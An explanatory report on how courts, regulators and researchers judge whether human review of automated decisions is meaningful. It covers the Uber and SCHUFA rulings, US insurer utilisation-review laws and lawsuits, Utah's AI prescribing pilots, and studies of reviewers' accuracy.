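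In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for damages under the state constitution's due process clause. They alleged that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to be heard. A few months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The ruling does not create a right to a human decision-maker. An agency could probably meet the court's objection by sending clear notices and offering a hearing before taking any money, even if software still made the initial finding.

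### Uber's two reviewers

After Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, four drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. Uber argued that people had checked its fraud findings. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they also had to examine other facts. Both had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description as enough to show meaningful human involvement.

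On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber's messages to them mentioned no specific conduct. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

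The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and its message told him what he had supposedly done. The court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. That is a low standard, because an interviewer can listen to a driver without having the power to change the result.

The successful drivers won access to information but did not get their accounts back. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the court interpreted this right as covering only decisions that are solely automated. A company that can prove real human involvement therefore also avoids the duty to explain its software. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) regrets this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian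 data protection authority, which granted a request for such information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

Where the right does apply, the court required Uber to disclose which factors it considered and their weights at an aggregate level, as Metikoš explains. In a linked ruling, the court required Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. According to WageIndicator, the drivers had asked about Ola's fraud scores, earning profiles and allocation of rides. Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

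In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for its delay in complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In a separate case in 2021, a court in Amsterdam did order Uber to reinstate other drivers within a week, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But this was a default judgment, so the court never heard Uber's evidence about its reviewers.

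### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision. Software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently.

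Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also denies that it automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which affected 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

Even if Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, that doesn't answer the finding on suspensions. A driver lost his income as soon as the software suspended him, and a reviewer who restored his account a few days later could not restore the days of work he had missed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. So the authority expected a decision gate, not just a later chance to override the suspension.

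The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber may never pay all of it. The article also cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

Uber also faces a claim over decisions it makes far more often than suspensions. The foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride without human involvement (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*). No company could have a person consider every ride in the few seconds available, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions or set pay differently.

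### When a credit score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, but in lending, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

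The state data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the German judges asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The CJEU read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Software alone produced this score, so the court readily treated it as solely automated. The court held that the score significantly affected applicants because the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

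Because the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, it did not have to examine how carefully bank staff read their files. Their conduct mattered only as evidence of how strongly the score affected applicants. The court feared that a narrower reading would let both companies avoid the rules. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because the bank had made it, and the bank generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

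The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. This settles a choice the 1995 directive had left to national legislators.

OQ still had to win her case in Germany. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the national court had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse her, whether the law allowed SCHUFA to make such decisions, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's conditions for them.

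The judgment does not settle how to treat a bank whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Like the supermarket recruiter who agreed with her tool 99% of the time, they may do so either because they obey the score or because it is accurate. Biber reports that the court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had described a lender whose part in the process is purely formal. The CJEU's phrase "draws strongly" could cover more than that, and the court gave no percentage or other test.

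Later rulings on credit checks have mostly concerned explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, and that a complex formula doesn't count as an explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the interests. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 after it failed to explain why its software had rejected credit card applications. According to PPC Land, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores in November 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

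### Every passenger match needs a person

The GDPR cases concern organisations that said a person was involved, or that did not need one. EU law on air passenger data makes human review compulsory. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares it with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority, according to the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*.

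Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the software identified. Without that review, the police could have wrongly stopped or questioned far more travellers.

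The CJEU also required member states to set clear, precise and objective criteria that staff can use to verify a match, as *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains. The staff must keep records so that others can check whether the review was lawful. If the staff and the software reach different conclusions, the authorities should give preference to the staff's. A traveller must be able to learn enough about why a decision was made to choose whether to go to court.

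Reviewers can do this only if they can find out why the software chose someone. The court therefore ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, describes this as a ban on black-box machine learning for assigning risk values. At least in this field, human review cannot make up for software whose results nobody can explain.

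### A judge with a risk score, and an officer at a screen

In two well-known cases outside the EU, the human decision-makers plainly had the power to depart from the software's output. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated due process because COMPAS's maker would not disclose how the tool weighted its factors.

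In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The trial judge had other reasons, including the seriousness of the conduct and Loomis's record, and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

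The court did require a written warning in every future sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must state, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as higher risk more often than it should. A judge who reads it learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction for a particular defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

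The English Court of Appeal put less trust in the person using the software. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software to compare faces in Cardiff crowds with a watch list. When the software reported a possible match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whom the cameras had probably scanned twice, argued that the practice was unlawful.

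In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on grounds other than a lack of human review. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the facial recognition cameras, and the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also breached its statutory duty to consider equality, because it never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

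The officer's check had reassured a lower court. The Court of Appeal replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the equality duty concerns what an authority finds out about its software. Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully but not a ban, so the force could use the cameras again once it had corrected these faults.

### What judges look for

A court can work out who actually decided by asking what would have happened without the software or without the person. The CJEU had a general finding about how banks behave, while the Wisconsin court had only a judge's statement about his own reasoning. That statement is much weaker evidence, because people can't easily tell how much a number has influenced them.

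Some courts have avoided the question. The Dutch government's SyRI system produced reports that flagged people for fraud investigation. In 2020, according to Biber, the Hague District Court found that such a report significantly affected a person's private life but declined to say whether it was an automated decision. The court instead struck down the SyRI legislation because the law didn't reveal enough about how the system worked, so it remains unclear how Article 22 treats a flag that leads only to an investigation.

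The information a reviewer has also matters, but even a well-informed reviewer can miss things. The officer in Cardiff could see both images, which is probably a better basis for a decision than most reviewers get. But he couldn't have discovered from one pair of faces that the software was less accurate for some groups. Finding that out requires comparing error rates across many people, which the force had not done.

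Judges have also considered how often reviewers change the outcome, though no court in these cases set a minimum rate. Reviewers of passenger data rejected most matches, while banks almost never departed from a low score. A high rejection rate is good evidence that reviewers are thinking for themselves, but it also suggests that the software is poor.

Recorded reasons helped the side that had them. Uber could point to an interview and a specific allegation in the case of the driver who lost, but to neither for the three who won. In Wisconsin, the sentence stood because the trial judge had given other reasons for it. Such records are easy to produce afterwards, though, so the date of a note may matter as much as its content.

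The outcome often depends on who must prove what. Under the GDPR an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, as the CJEU noted in *SCHUFA*, and Uber lost largely because it could not show what its reviewers had done. In *Bridges* the police had a duty to investigate whether the software was biased, so the claimant did not have to prove that it was. Loomis, by contrast, had to show that the judge had relied on an improper factor. His objection that COMPAS took account of his sex failed partly because he could not prove that this had affected his sentence.

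MiDAS treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud, which put the burden of proof on claimants before they reached a court. Australia's Robodebt similarly made people disprove debts that software had calculated from averaged income. In 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one woman's debt invalid because the averages could not establish that she owed anything.

### Is a warning or a power to depart enough?

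*Loomis* most clearly supports the view that it is enough to warn decision-makers about a tool and leave them free to reject its output. The two EU judgments and *Bridges* weigh against that view, but they concerned different legal questions. The due process question in *Loomis* was whether one defendant's sentence was fair. The English equality duty in *Bridges* covers an authority's conduct towards everyone its cameras might scan, and an officer's freedom to reject a match does not fulfil it.

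SCHUFA is harder to reconcile with *Loomis*. The banks were free to lend to people with low scores, but the CJEU gave this no weight because the banks hardly ever did so. If SCHUFA printed a warning on every score and the banks went on refusing the same applicants, the score would presumably still count as the decision. Under Wisconsin's rule, appeal courts review a single sentence and the reasons the judge gave for it, so a judge who sent every high-risk defendant to prison but always cited the seriousness of the offence would be difficult to catch.

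Italian courts have differed over the software that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools, sometimes far from home. Biber contrasts two rulings from 2019. In April the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the ministry could not use software to avoid the ordinary principles of administrative law, and that judges and citizens must be able to understand the rule the software applies. In September the regional court for Lazio went further, holding that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" and can never replace an official's judgment, even if it works perfectly. On that view, a better explanation of the software would not have made the ministry's procedure lawful.

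In the Uber case, the two Amsterdam courts disagreed mainly about evidence. Both accepted that human involvement had to be meaningful, and both heard about the same team and protocols. The district court found a credible description of the procedure sufficient, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the team had done about each of the four drivers.

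## When must a licensed professional make the decision?

The strictest decision gates are those where the law names the profession that must decide. A claims manager at a health insurer could study a patient's file, understand it and have full authority to change the result. That would satisfy most tests of meaningful human involvement. But in California she couldn't refuse treatment on medical grounds, because she isn't a licensed clinician.

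The clearest examples come from American health insurance, where insurers often check whether treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it (utilisation review). Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to cover 12 more physiotherapy sessions for a patient who has had a knee replacement. The insurer can approve the request, refuse it, approve only six sessions or delay the decision.

### California's SB 1120

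California already required a licensed clinician to make refusals of this kind. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) extended the rule to software from 1 January 2025. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) cites news reports about insurers' use of such tools.

Under the act, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. The professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. For the knee patient, this presumably includes the surgeon's reasons for requesting 12 sessions. The act sets no minimum time for the review.

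It also bars an insurer's tool from relying solely on data about groups, so the tool can't recommend six sessions just because most knee patients need six.

The act is unclear about whether software may approve care by itself. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that software may approve it. But the next sentence of the act reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional, and an approval seems to be such a determination. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the act as requiring a professional to decide approvals as well. The act's purpose favours allowing software to approve care, since a patient who gets the sessions her surgeon requested has little need of protection from her insurer. An insurer could perhaps avoid the problem by approving some treatments for everyone, without assessing necessity.

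The act covers any "other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by showing that its program isn't AI. It appears to apply whether the insurer reviews a request before, during or after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. According to Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, it also covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, as long as this doesn't jeopardise federal funding. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating two other large groups, private Medicare plans and plans that employers fund themselves.

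### Other states and Medicare

Several states have passed similar laws, but small differences in wording matter. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only prevents AI from being the sole basis for a denial. An insurer whose doctors nearly always accept the software's recommendation has a better defence in Nebraska than in Texas.

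Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland's rules, which took effect in October 2025, are similar to California's.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has the clearest rule on approvals. Many members have a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, these plans must have a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise review a request before they refuse care on medical grounds, even in part. They can approve care without this review. The Medicare agency explained in February 2024 that plans may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end nursing home care on the prediction alone and must consider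 the patient's current condition.

Medicare has since brought software into its traditional programme too, through a pilot called WISeR that began in six states in January 2026. The pilot pays technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to recommend against payment. The companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, so the clinicians work for businesses that gain from refusals. A licence makes a clinician answerable to a professional board, but it doesn't remove the pressure to refuse.

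### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Requiring a doctor to make the decision does little for patients if the doctor signs without reviewing the case. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the denials together took about 100 hours.

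Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna considers good reasons for it. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a doctor for denial. Patients who sued in federal court in California in July 2023 allege that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the files.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review takes place after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care. Patients can still be left with a bill for that treatment. SB 1120 covers both non-AI software and reviews after treatment, so neither of Cigna's points would exempt such a system, but the act was not in force in 2022.

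In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of the claims and let others continue. He held that the patients had plausibly alleged that Cigna's use of PxDx conflicted with the insurance plans, which stated that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Because a judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, Drozd made no finding about how long the doctors spent or what they read.

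### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns Medicare Advantage members who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg, say that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home while he still needed it, and that they then paid for it themselves for about a year, until he died.

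The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment and pressed staff to follow them. They also allege a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. But they say only about 0.2% of members appeal. Those members probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the success rate on appeal can't show how often the program was wrong overall. The figure is still worrying because the same weaknesses may have affected people who never appealed.

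UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says the company's medical directors make those decisions according to Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to continue because UnitedHealth's documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that either insurer's doctors failed to make the decisions.

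Both surviving cases depend heavily on what the insurers promised their members. An insurer could avoid this kind of claim by removing the promise from its documents, though it would still have to comply with the Medicare rule or any state law that applies.

### Can the clinician check the software's reasons?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug and device regulator, approaches the clinician's role from the opposite direction. It doesn't decide who may treat a patient, but whether a piece of software is a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

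- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. To meet the last one, a developer should explain in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show when patient information is missing. A program that recommends an antibiotic might display the test result, the allergy record and the guideline it applied. If it showed only a score, the doctor would have nothing to check. The guidance also takes into account that even a good explanation may not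 help a doctor who must act within minutes.

The new guidance is more lenient in one respect. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the test concerns what the software lets doctors do, so a program could pass even if a hospital's doctors accepted every recommendation without opening the explanation. A program that fails isn't banned, but before selling it, its maker may need to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. That evidence partly makes up for the doctor's inability to check each recommendation.

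### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has gone further by letting software make a decision that the law normally reserves for a licensed prescriber. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild or moderate acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI can choose only preapproved treatments, and cases that need oral medication go to a clinician.

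The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot allow this alone. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it must work with the agency that regulates the industry, here the professional licensing division. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla operate for 12 months but states that Utah does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and injured patients can still sue.

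Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how often reviews take place in the second and third stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly checks of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, with reviews at least weekly in the second and of a 10% sample each month in the third. A physician also reviews every side effect and every case the AI refers onwards.

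Nolla told patients that the first stage would last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Not all the physicians who supply that figure are independent, since Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is on the team that oversees the pilot.

This is a waiver, because Utah has suspended its licensing rule for a limited time. The conditions still require some of the evidence that an equivalent mechanism would need. But in the second stage, a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before a physician reviews the prescription.

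### The earlier dispute over refills

Utah had already approved a similar pilot for repeat prescriptions, which the company Doctronic has run since January 2026. It covers about 190 medicines, according to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that opposes letting software refill prescriptions autonomously. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% of later ones are due for random review.

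In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a fair answer about patients at the time, but the board was objecting to the pilot's next phase. The board has only an advisory role. Its head, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

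Utah can waive only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises unanswered federal questions, including whether the system is a medical device and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. The system is probably a device under the FDA's four conditions, because it analyses photographs of patients' faces and, after the first stage, no clinician sees its recommendation before it takes effect. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the Doctronic programme.

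### What could 100 patients reveal?

If each patient receives one prescription, physicians will have checked 100 prescriptions by the end of the first stage. That is enough to expose a tool that often makes mistakes. If 5% of its prescriptions were wrong and physicians recognised every error, they would have only a 0.6% chance of finding none.

A record with no errors doesn't rule out rare ones. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate, which is about 3/*n*. The third row of the table uses a made-up figure of 1,000 prescriptions a month.

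| Stage | Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3.0% |
| Next 400 patients | 400 | 0.7% |
| One month of 10% sampling | 100 | 3.0% |

The ban on serious adverse events is easier to satisfy than it sounds. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients would be seriously harmed, and a 61% chance that none of the 500 would be. Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows whether the patients have improved.

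A sample of 100 prescriptions is too small to show reliably whether a tool meets the 95% agreement target. If Nolla needs agreement on at least 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, a tool with a long-run physician agreement rate of 92% would still pass about 18% of the time. A tool with a true rate of 96%, close to the figure Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fail about 21% of the time.

Sampling in the third stage can show whether the tool has become much worse, but it will miss most individual mistakes. If five of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were dangerous, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one. The physicians' review of every reported side effect should catch some of those the sample missed, though only after the patient has been harmed. If nine months of samples contained no errors, the highest plausible error rate would be about 0.3%, provided that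 nobody had changed the AI in the meantime.

Small groups of patients are even harder to protect this way. If ten of the first 100 patients had dark skin and the AI treated all ten correctly, its error rate for them could still be as high as 26%. The state could ask Nolla to recruit more patients with dark skin before moving to the next stage.

Even in a large sample, agreement with physicians doesn't prove that the AI is right. A physician who sees only the same photographs and answers as the AI may make the same mistake, for example if a patient has left out an allergy. The agreement rate also depends on who reviews the cases. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, but the rate rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would have failed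 on the first figure and passed on the second.

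## How well do human overseers catch errors?

Rules on human oversight assume that people can tell when a system is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and identifies three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, letting officials depart from the algorithm's advice, and requiring "meaningful" human input. It concludes that none of them reliably protects people, because most studies show that people are bad at judging which algorithmic advice to follow.

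Human overseers can accept a system's wrong outputs and override its correct ones. London police officers judged about three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

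Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than the AI Act does. He means a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so he doesn't assess supervisors who watch for trends or stop a faulty system.

### A hiring tool that favoured men

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much borrowed money to return. Professionals earned more if they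 picked someone who had done well.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

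The warning made little difference, as participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its predictions. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals still followed the AI often enough that its prejudices affected their choices.

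Researchers at the University of Washington found that people's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which may explain part of the difference, since participants had little reason of their own to prefer one of them over another.

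### When a person makes the machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people working alone, and against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

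People working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a result.

The average hides a large difference between two situations. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both effects with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

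| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human review will tend to help less as AI improves. Their data end in mid-2023, and today's models outperform people at many more tasks.

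These results are a serious problem for anyone who defends human review on accuracy alone, but they don't show that it is useless. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who introduces errors into four easy cases and catches one error that would have killed a patient lowers the average but may still be worth having. The experiments also varied widely, and few resembled a real workplace.

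### Doctors with language models

Several recent trials have tested whether doctors notice when a language model is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

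In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases in a study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

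*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists seem to have done much better. They lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of observations. But this percentage is out of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. If a tool is wrong once in 500 cases and doctors accept every error, the figure would also be 0.2%. To judge oversight, we need to know what share of the tool's errors people catch.

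### Do overseers lose their skills?

A doctor who relies on AI for years may lose the ability to check it or to work without it. Evidence from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on a screen, is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something other than the introduction of AI may explain the drop.

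Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. The before and after figures were nearly the same once adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

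### Why people miss errors

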